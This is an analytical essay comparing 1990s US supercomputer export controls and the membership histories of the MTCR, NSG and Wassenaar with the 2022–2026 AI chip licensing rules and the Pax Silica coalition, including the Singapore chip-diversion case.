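Brazil is the best example of a state that got supercomputer controls eased by reforming. In 1990 IBM wanted to sell supercomputers to the University of São Paulo and to Embraer, an aircraft maker with a stake in the missile firm Orbita. Brazil then met none of the US Commerce Department's five non-proliferation criteria, and the one supercomputer it had received could process only data for oil exploration. By July 1999 it had given up its missile projects, joined the MTCR and the NSG and ratified the NPT, and Clinton moved it from tier 2 of the US computer export controls to the less restricted tier 1. Brazil lost this advantage in January 2001, when Clinton merged the two tiers and so gave the same treatment to more than 100 countries that had done less.

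Reform does not explain how tier 3 countries were treated. India, China and Russia had the same rising limit, although India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and Russia had diverted computers to a weapons laboratory. GAO still listed all three in tier 3 in 2006, two years after China joined the NSG. Brazil reached tier 1 without joining Wassenaar.

The machines that China, Russia and India built themselves did not force the change either. In 1998 American officials put China's computers at about 2,500 MTOPS, though China claimed 13,000 for its latest. One official believed that Russia had never built a machine faster than 2,000, which was also the Energy Department's figure for India's PARAM. All three estimates were well below the 7,000 limit that already applied to civilian buyers. The Chinese and Indian machines also relied on American technology, so they were partly a result of the trade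 in ordinary chips.

Goodman and colleagues argued in 1995 that governments could no longer control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), because firms sold them in large numbers through many dealers, and customers could upgrade them without the maker's knowledge. They expected this threshold to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. GAO objected in 1998 that they had not proved this. It found that American firms dominated the market, that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and that tier 3 countries could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions.

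GAO was right about complete computers, but components mattered more. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that US exports of computers and components were helping to create foreign supply. Controlling the components would have meant licensing the processors in millions of office machines. Commercial pressure probably also made the limits rise faster than necessary, since the US government was already pressing Japan for a higher limit in 1993, years before clusters reached 70,000 MTOPS.

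The easing did some harm to security. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, concluded that better computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May, because the tests gave them data to feed into the machines. A country designing its first simple bomb needed only a personal computer.

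In December 2002, Wassenaar's members followed the United States in raising their limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The United States had adopted the higher figure for tier 3 nine months earlier. India had no part in Wassenaar's decision because it did not join until 2017.

### The comparison with AI chips

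IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 again sorted countries into tiers and used a single measure of processing power. Any such measure becomes outdated as designs change, and buyers can still link permitted chips to make up for forbidden ones. Supervision is no easier now, because a large AI data centre has many users and purposes, which makes it much more like the Bangalore computer than the machine that forecast the monsoon.

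Chipmaking, however, is much more concentrated. In the 1990s the United States and Japan dominated the market for finished supercomputers, but the processors that undermined the controls were ordinary commercial products. The most powerful AI chips are specialised products for data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can therefore control the chips and the equipment for making them without licensing every office computer. A country trying to repeat PARAM today would have to use weaker chips or obtain controlled ones illegally.

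The purpose of the computing also differs. Much weapons design consists of problems of a fixed size, so ordinary computers eventually became good enough for many of the tasks that the controls were meant to hinder. AI developers, by contrast, compete to train and run better models than their rivals, and the computing they need to keep up has risen with the supply. A delay of a few years may matter more in that competition than it did for a weapons programme with a fixed goal, even though the computing needed to match any given model becomes cheaper with time.

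## AI chip buyers under licence join Pax Silica, 2025 and 2026

The United States began requiring licences for AI chips sent to China in October 2022 and extended the requirement to the Gulf states a year later. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its signatories promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology, but they have no common control list and no duty to tell each other which sales they refuse. Signing has not freed buyers from American licences. Singapore signed a second, more detailed declaration on 15 November 2026, and four days later a new American rule required licences for advanced chips sent there.

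### Who needed a licence, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first chip rule, aimed at China, on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers built around them and equipment for making chips, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Chinese companies could get round a rule about one country by buying through a subsidiary abroad, or through a dealer in a third country who would import the chips and send them on. BIS tried to close both routes with a second rule, in force from 17 November 2023. It kept the licence requirement for the whole of China and added more chips and more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Exporters also need a licence to supply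 a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary operates, which BIS confirmed in May 2026 after some confusion, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS chose the additional countries from lists it already had. Country Group D in the American export regulations lists countries of concern by the reason for concern, and the 2023 rule applied to countries in three of its columns.

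| Country group | Reason for listing | Some members in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan |
| D:4 | Missile technology | United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Iran, North Korea |

A few countries in these columns, such as Israel, escaped because BIS also counted them among its partners.

The United Arab Emirates and Qatar therefore came to need licences for AI chips because they were on a list drawn up to slow the spread of missiles, though their data centres had little to do with missiles. BIS was probably more worried about chips reaching China through the Gulf, and the list covered the countries that concerned it.

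India had also been on that list until January 2011, when the Commerce Department moved it into the group for MTCR members. Indian buyers therefore needed no licence when BIS started using D:4 for AI chips in 2023. Nobody can have intended this in 2011. India would probably have left the list anyway when it joined the MTCR in 2016, which makes the exemption one of the few practical benefits its missile diplomacy brought in an unrelated field. The department had listed Brazil's rockets in 1992, but by 2023 Brazil was in none of the three columns and needed no licence either.

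In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace these lists with a single worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained largely shut out. Most other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there without special approval would have shared a national ceiling equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips. The rule would have tightened access for India and Brazil, which had not faced a limit before.

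The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. American companies and foreign partners had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited diplomatic tensions with countries relegated to "second-tier" status, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reported. The country tiers stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

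Meanwhile China, the main target of the controls, got easier terms without having to join any group. In December 2025 the administration authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer had to screen its own customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely.

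### The Gulf states and India sign

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed the first Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted that India and Brazil were missing.

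Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The Emirates had already agreed with Washington on the terms of its chip supply. During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave its first approval for a local buyer, authorising the Emirati AI company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

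In return, the Emirates offered investment and looser ties with China. In March 2025 they had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

All of this came before the UAE signed the declaration, so signing it cannot be why the country got the chips. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain received an authorisation of the same size on the same day as G42, yet The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not list Saudi Arabia as a member the following June. The bilateral deals set the conditions, and the UAE joined Pax Silica afterwards.

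India was invited later. The American ambassador in New Delhi announced in January 2026 that an invitation was coming, and India signed there in February. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told the audience that America's friends and allies faced "daily threats of economic coercion and blackmail", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Unlike the Gulf states, India did not need a licence to buy chips. But it had reason to want a voice, because the AI Diffusion Rule had shown how easily Washington could put it in a lower tier.

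Argentina, Chile, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and several others joined the coalition at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The signatories include the European Union, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced. Kazakhstan is another buyer under licence, since the 2023 chip rule covered it through the national-security column. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries besides the EU and Taiwan. He reports criticism that the grouping is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but thinks it is still worth building on.

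### What the signatories undertake

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long and mostly covers investment, infrastructure and trade. Export controls come up in one sentence near the end, in which the signatories acknowledge that they should help each other enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own policy, however loose, and agrees only that it should help the others enforce theirs.

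Pax Silica's signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to finished models. The MTCR's members, by contrast, have affirmed that membership entitles nobody to another member's technology. Pax Silica therefore gives buyers a little more reason to hope for supply, although a promise to "endeavor" binds nobody and the text does not define a trusted partner.

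The wording of the declaration varies slightly between published versions. The version NE Global reprinted includes a paragraph praising Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, which a copy on a Lithuanian government website omits. This difference probably doesn't affect the passage on sensitive technologies, but supplier groups are stricter about having a single text.

On 15 November 2026, ten governments went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the text from a State Department release. The release uses "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence"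 in American government documents.

The signatories agreed on two kinds of assets to protect. One is sensitive technology, defined as the goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies on both. It proposes five working groups, on these subjects:

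- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

According to Open Magazine, Helberg told the Financial Times that one country may design a chip, another may own the equipment to produce it and a third may ship it. His point was that no government can protect the whole supply chain alone. The supplier groups were built on the same reasoning, but they also set out procedures that licensing officers can follow. Neither the first declaration nor the State Department's account of the second contains such procedures.

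| | Existing supplier groups | Pax Silica's declarations |
|---|---|---|
| What to control | Common lists with technical thresholds | Two broad categories, no listed items |
| Refused sales | Members notify each other, at least for some goods and buyers | No provision |
| A refused buyer tries another member | Consultation first in the NSG and MTCR, notice afterwards in Wassenaar | No provision |
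| Decisions | Consensus | No stated rule |
| Supply to other members | No entitlement | An aim, for "trusted partners" |

The declarations are not legally binding, but this is a lesser difference because the supplier groups' guidelines are not binding either. An official in Doha could not use the San Francisco Declaration to determine whether a shipment of servers needs a licence. Nobody would have to tell the official if a company had already failed to get the same servers from Japan.

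The working group on security could draw up a list or a system of notices, but the signatories have not said that it will. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found that most questions about carrying out the declaration, including funding, were still open. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, but public records do not show how much Congress has provided.

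One project comes closer to export control. In August the State Department invited bids, worth up to $50 million each, for a system to verify cargo, beginning in Panama. The system would give shipments a cryptographic record and compare manifests with customs declarations, so that inspectors could pick out suspicious loads and let trusted shippers through faster. It might catch smuggled chips, but each country's law would still determine which chips count as smuggled.

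### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent AI chips that they could not import. BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and let a customer in Shanghai train a model on them.

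The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rates about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Newer chips would reach it in smaller numbers.

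The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later takes on such customers, its owner or operator must get a licence. Owners and operators already serving such customers must get one within 90 days of the rule taking effect to continue. BIS made an exception for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

In the second part of the rule, BIS restored the licence requirement for destinations in the three D columns and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent need no licence for chips going to the five, provided that exporters report on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports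 as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep filling a data centre in Singapore or São Paulo with chips without a licence, while a Singaporean or Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. Because the distinction depends on the company's nationality, a host government cannot change it.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. The same rule finally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule.

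The rule's authorship was unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That description omits the State Department, which runs Pax Silica. This may help explain why two parts of the same government treated Singapore so differently within a week.

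### Singapore signs and needs a licence

Singapore was a partner in Pax Silica from the start, signing the first declaration in December 2025 and the second on Sunday 15 November 2026. BIS dated its press release about the chip rule the same day. The rule became public on Monday and took effect on Thursday.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, had long been under investigation. Singapore's police and customs had opened an inquiry into several companies in February 2025. That June they let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents on site, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). The case returned to the news in early November 2026 because of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and he resigned.

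The government responded mildly at first, calling Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and saying it did not condone companies that used the country to get round other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. In San Francisco the next day, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026) in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. She also met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for that access. Neither side is reported to have invoked the declaration both governments had signed two days before.

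Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate further American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips, but said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its inquiry into Megaspeed therefore concerned possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, an offence under Singapore's own law. Supplier groups solve this problem with common lists that each member writes into its own law, but Pax Silica has given Singapore no list of AI chips to adopt.

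Wong also played down the damage. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip sales revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most go straight from the factory to another country without entering Singapore. These figures make the harm to Singapore look small, but they also explain American suspicions, because a company in Singapore can order chips that the country's customs officers will never see. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a greater danger for the region, where the rule could end a boom in data centres. Megaspeed has been building a large data centre in Malaysia.

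Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro, an American server maker. If that is accurate, the two governments were not reliably sharing information eleven months after jointly declaring this important.

The other four countries on the list had not signed either declaration. The new requirement is a reversal for Brazil. Its reforms had earned it the loosest American computer controls in 1999, and it still belongs to the MTCR and the NSG. BIS cited the risk of diversion for Brazil, as it did for the other four. That risk is unrelated to Brazil's own weapons or its record in either group.

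### Objections in Beijing and Manila

Chinese commentary has revived the old complaint about cartels. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the declaration's ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. It predicts that excluding China will raise costs and that the signatories' own companies will lose a market. The declaration does not name China, but its passages on economic coercion and "non-market" practices are almost certainly aimed at it.

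The complaint applies better to the American chip rules than to the San Francisco declaration. The declaration doesn't require signatories to refuse China anything, and several of them trade heavily with China. The United States excludes China through its own licensing rules, which it didn't need a coalition to impose.

In the Philippines, which belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign in San Francisco, the opposition comes from people who would live near supply-chain facilities. The government has agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, covering an area the size of 3,000 football fields. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The government estimates that the site could use up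 to 90 million litres of water a day. Farmers and activists fear for local water and electricity supplies, and say the project could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

Their grievance is about land and water and has little to do with export controls, but it still matters for how durable the coalition is. Membership in the supplier groups places little burden on a country's population, because licensing offices and a few exporters do the work. A government that joins Pax Silica for the investment, however, may have to defend a very visible project at home.

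### Partners in control or buyers seeking supply

Some of the evidence suggests that former targets are becoming partners in control, and the new rule has given them something to control. The Emirates and Singapore make no advanced AI chips, but a data centre in either country can supply computing to a Chinese company just as a chip factory can. American officials cannot easily monitor every customer from Washington, so they need the host government's help. The NSG recognised a similar interest when it opened membership to states that nuclear goods pass through, as well as states that make them. Singapore's inspections and G42's break with Chinese suppliers are real acts of restraint or cooperation, despite what the declarations leave out.

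The other reading is that buyers sign to secure supply. Signing commits them to little, since a government can endorse both texts without changing a law or refusing a customer. The first declaration offers the prospect of access to technology, and the Emirates joined it while making a very large purchase. Sellers have an interest in the arrangement too. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington no longer thinks it essential to slow its competitors and wants larger markets to pay for the next generation of chips. On that view the coalition is partly a way to increase sales, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) likewise describes its aim as competing with China over supply chains.

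The second reading fits the Gulf states better. Their restraint came from conditions attached to particular chips and began before Pax Silica existed. But if buyers sign to secure supply, Singapore gained little, and India already faced no licence requirement. Washington has so far decided who needs a licence by its own view of where chips leak, and has not treated a signature as evidence of that. The talks between Teo and Kessler could change this. If Singapore gets an exemption in return for checks on its data centres, other buyers will have a reason to offer the same checks.

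## What got targets admitted, and what admission changed

Every target that entered a supplier group could sell controlled goods, had begun to control its own exports and had American support. China had missiles to sell and a control list when the MTCR refused it in October 2004, but the United States opposed its entry. India had all three when it applied to the NSG in 2016, but China kept it out. Since joining, Brazil and India have given the groups little trouble, while China has continued building reactors in Pakistan and Russia has vetoed new controls.

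The table compares the admissions with the two refusals. Its last column is provisional, because the Pax Silica coalition dates only from December 2025 and has no control list.

| | Brazil: MTCR, 1995 | Russia: MTCR and Wassenaar, 1995 | China: NSG, 2004 | India: MTCR, Wassenaar and Australia Group, 2016–18 | China: MTCR refusal, 2004 | India: NSG deadlock since 2016 | Pax Silica buyers, 2025–26 (provisional) |
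|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could supply | Rockets, missile know-how | Arms, missiles, rocket engines | Reactors, nuclear materials | Missiles, dual-use chemicals | Missiles and parts | Nuclear goods and, it hoped, thorium-based fuel | Computing from data centres |
| Reforms | Civilian space agency, export law | New export-control system | Export rules and lists | Export law, lists matched to the groups' | Missile control list | Export law, separate civilian and military nuclear sites | Company-level conditions in the Gulf, inspections in Singapore |
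| Sponsor | United States | United States | United States | United States, France, Russia | None as committed | United States | United States |
| Gave up | Ballistic missile projects | New arms contracts with Iran, on paper | Nothing new of substance | No weapons | Sales of complete missiles | Some freedom to test and export | Chinese equipment at the Emirati firm G42 |
| Kept | Satellite launcher | Long-range missiles | Nuclear weapons, Pakistani contracts | Nuclear weapons, long-range missiles | All its own missiles | Nuclear weapons | National export policies |
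| Gained | Standing, space cooperation | Votes and vetoes | Vote and veto | Votes, easier American licensing | Relief from some sanctions | Nuclear trade without a vote | Chips, through separate deals |
| Objectors | None at the vote | United States, until the promise on Iran | Some American officials and legislators | Italy | United States above all | China, and several defenders of the NPT | China, from outside |
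| Conduct afterwards | No known illegal transfers | Leaks, then vetoes | Five more reactors for Pakistan | No known obstruction, disputed trade with Russia | Firms still sell parts | Export pledges, no vote | Too early to judge |

### Suppliers outside the rules

The MTCR's founders left out the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles, and China, which was about to enter it. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) says the founders meant the regime to discriminate and to demand good behaviour of anyone who joined. By 1993 the members had accepted that their own export controls could not stop the spread of missiles. They began to recruit suppliers they had once targeted, including Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa.

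The same reasoning appears in later cases. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* describes India and South Korea as valuable members because both run varied missile programmes, India has nuclear weapons, and South Korea has historically kept open the option of building them. It argues that the regime should stay limited to the states with the most significant missile technology.

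But the groups also admitted many states with few relevant exports to restrain. Malta, for example, joined the NSG alongside China in 2004. The journal article *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* found that many members had no relevant weapons programmes, civilian or military, and no capacity to export. It argued that mixing suppliers and non-suppliers under the consensus rule had become counterproductive, and recommended admitting only active exporters.

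Being an important supplier did not guarantee entry either. In 1998 the MTCR's members again invited China to join, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but in 2004 they turned China down. A target's exports gave members a reason to admit it, but they also had to believe that it would stop the exports they objected to.

### Refusals, offers and changes of strategy

Denial had its clearest effect in South America. The embargo nearly halted Brazil's launcher, and Bowen attributes the end of Argentina's Condor-2 missile in 1990 largely to a similar embargo and American diplomatic pressure. But denial can slow a programme without making the country want to join the MTCR. Bowen thought in 1997 that India's missiles would have been much further along without the embargo, yet India did not join for another 19 years, and by then it had built the rocket engine that the United States had tried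 to deny it.

Pressure worked better when Washington also had something to offer, as it did with Russia in 1993. That year Russia cut back its rocket-engine sale to India, promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and signed an agreement that let it sell satellite launches.

China responded to a wider set of incentives. West (2007), in *Putting Reins on the Dragon*, a master's thesis, tested nine explanations for the export controls China had built since 1992. He found support for five of them:

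- China wanted foreign technology and trade.
- It wanted calmer relations with the United States and Japan.
- It hoped for more leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan.
- It feared that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction.
- It was moving away from socialism.

He rejected the idea that China was joining a common defence with the democracies, pressuring Taiwan by denying it strategic goods, or trying to weaken illiberal governments. He could not confirm that contact with democracies had made Chinese policy more liberal.

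A study of one country cannot show which motives mattered most when they mostly pushed in the same direction. But West's evidence suggests that a government may adopt export controls because it benefits from doing so, without sharing the values of the governments that want them. This also helps explain why China armed Pakistan. West argues that China did so to balance India, and that this interest often outweighed its non-proliferation commitments. The benefits of keeping those commitments influenced China more where it had less at stake.

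New governments explain some of the other cases. Civilians had replaced generals in Argentina and Brazil, South Africa was moving to majority rule, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. But India and China joined without any comparable change of political system, so such a change was not a condition of entry. A change of strategy fits all the admissions better, but it is a weaker explanation than it seems because outsiders often infer the new strategy from the same reforms they use it to explain.

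### Washington's choice of partners

Research on other international bodies gives good reason to expect export-control groups to admit friendly states more easily. *Who Joins the Club* (Davis 2025) reports that, across more than 200 multilateral economic organisations, states were more likely to belong if they had alliances with existing members or voted like them at the UN. Allies also entered faster and with fewer conditions than rivals. Vague entry criteria let members favour friendly states, and the MTCR's criteria are at least as vague. But the organisations in the study mostly deal with trade and money, so the findings are only a guide to what might happen in groups that control weapons technology.

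China's applications to the NSG and the MTCR in 2004 come closest to a controlled comparison, because the two groups had many of the same members. The United States supported China's entry to the NSG, which admitted it, and opposed its entry to the MTCR, which did not. But China also had a better record on nuclear exports than on missile exports, so US policy may have reflected that record more than it determined the outcomes.

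India's case is stronger evidence that partnership helps targets get admitted. The United States went from sanctioning India to sponsoring its membership, although India kept every weapon that had worried Washington. Chaurasiya (2024) likewise treats the US nuclear deal as the background to India's pursuit of membership. Even with US sponsorship, Italy delayed India's entry to the MTCR over an unrelated dispute, and US lobbying has not persuaded China to stop blocking India's entry to the NSG.

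Davis's finding about easier terms fits the missile regime less well. South Korea, an American ally, negotiated for five years before Washington backed its admission. Russia had been the main adversary until a few years before it joined, and it got an exemption that no ally had needed.

### The price of entry

The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy*, issued on 27 September 1993, required countries seeking American support for membership in the MTCR to "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs", which Brazil later did. Because the policy also allowed help with members' peaceful launchers, critics feared that the regime would become a "missile supermarket" that states joined to get help with larger rockets.

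**Argentina** gave up its Condor-2 missile before the policy existed. The missile was meant to fly 800 to 1,000 kilometres, and firms from MTCR countries had supplied much of its technology. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed a plan to give Egypt and Iraq 200 missiles each. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993, too early to benefit from the more tolerant American view of space launchers.

**South Africa** gave up even a rocket it described as civilian. In September 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on it for importing missile technology from Israel. President F. W. de Klerk called President George H. W. Bush to protest, and Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew offered to let South Africa keep a "peaceful" launcher if it accepted inspections. Sokolski (1993), in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program*, recounts how he and other American officials got this offer withdrawn.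 They argued that engineers could reprogram a launcher as a missile within hours, too quickly for inspectors to give useful warning, and that the project would never make money.

The Americans then told South African officials in Cape Town that they would support MTCR membership only if South Africa gave up the launcher. Over dinner the foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what his country would get in return. Sokolski replied that cancelling the rocket would free as much as a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained aerospace engineers for other work. The government stopped subsidising the project and told its managers to make it profitable. They spent a year looking for customers in Europe and found essentially none, while officials at the International Monetary Fund warned that continued spending on the rocket could make it difficult to get new loans.

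South Africa abandoned the launcher on 30 June 1993, less than three months before the White House announced that it would consider helping members' launch programmes. It joined the MTCR shortly before Brazil, which kept its launcher. Sokolski was defending his own success and probably gives American persuasion too much credit. Bowen also reports that South Africa considered the rocket uneconomic and hoped membership would improve its access to sensitive technology.

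**South Korea** joined the MTCR under a looser missile range limit than it already had. In 1979 it had promised the United States not to develop missiles with a range above 180 kilometres, in exchange for American parts and technology. It wanted more range because of North Korea's missiles. On 17 January 2001 South Korea announced a new limit of 300 kilometres, and the United States declared its support for immediate membership the same day (Wagner 2001, *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*). The new guidelines allowed missiles up to the MTCR's own threshold, according to the State Department's statement (Boucher 2001, *New Republic of Korea Missile Guidelines*).

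MTCR members unanimously approved South Korea's admission in Paris on 26 March 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Joins MTCR* (2001). The MTCR restricts only exports, so the limits on the range of South Korea's own missiles came from its alliance with the United States. In October 2012 the two allies raised the range limit to 800 kilometres. South Korean media reported that the payload limit for drones also rose, from 500 to 2,500 kilograms, according to Arms Control Today's *South Korea Extends Missile Range*.

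**Russia** joined in 1995 under a special exception that let it keep its long-range missiles. The Clinton administration supported it after settling disputes over Russian rocket sales to India and Brazil, and the State Department judged that Russia's new export controls could enforce the guidelines. Ukraine, which had inherited intercontinental missile factories, then asked for similar treatment. It refused to give up its Scud missiles or its right to build new ones with ranges of 300 to 500 kilometres. Ukraine was a member by October 1998.

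Stronger applicants generally gave up less to join. Nobody could expect Russia to scrap its nuclear missiles in return for membership, and by 2016 nobody asked India to scrap its own. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up projects they had not finished and could hardly afford. Timing also mattered, as South Africa's near miss shows, and so did dependence on the United States. South Korea had a far larger economy than Ukraine, but it relied on American technology and needed American consent to extend its missiles' range.

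When states joined, the group had the least influence over the weapons of those with the most to export, so its members depended more on those states' later restraint.

### How the new members behaved

Russia disappointed almost at once on the first test of co-optation, whether a member restrains its own exports. In late 1995 guidance parts made for Russian submarine missiles turned up in Jordan on their way to Iraq. Reports in January 1997 revealed that Iran had received parts, production technology and plans for the SS-4, a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres. The head of the defence committee in Russia's parliament disclosed that eight Scud launchers and at least 24 missiles had gone illegally to Armenia in 1996. Moscow denied any involvement in these transfers, and American investigators concluded that it had not approved the shipment to Iraq. Weak enforcement could explain some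 of this as well as bad faith, but either way Russia's export-control system had not worked as the State Department expected.

Older members had compliance problems too. According to SIPRI, when the MTCR's members discussed compliance in 2001, attention fell on how the United States, as well as Russia, carried out its obligations. Earlier, West European firms had helped Argentina build the Condor-2, which showed that founding members could enforce the rules poorly.

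Brazil does better on all three tests, although it had few controlled goods to export. It is not known to have blocked the MTCR's work, and its diplomats have not disputed the regime's purpose. The United States still demanded further reform after Brazil joined. According to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry, Secretary of State Warren Christopher stressed the importance of signing the NPT when he visited in early 1996. Brazil ratified the treaty two years later.

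India also passes the second and third tests, as far as outsiders can tell. The restraint test is harder to apply. Indian firms have sold to Russia, and whether that counts as a failure depends on whether restraint means following the group's rules or sharing its Western members' view of which buyers are dangerous.

China is the clearest case of a member passing one test and failing others. It has largely stopped contesting the NSG's existence, but it fails the test of restraint over Pakistan and the test of not blocking the group over India. These results are compatible, because a government has less reason to attack a group's rules once it can veto changes to them.

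Russia both led and obstructed the MTCR. It chaired the group from October 2021 to October 2022, including nearly eight months of its full-scale war in Ukraine. At the 2021 meeting in Sochi, its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, noted that there were no legally binding agreements on missiles and called for an "inclusive" dialogue. India and China had made similar appeals for universal rules from outside the groups. Chairing a group is therefore poor evidence that a state has accepted the group's approach.

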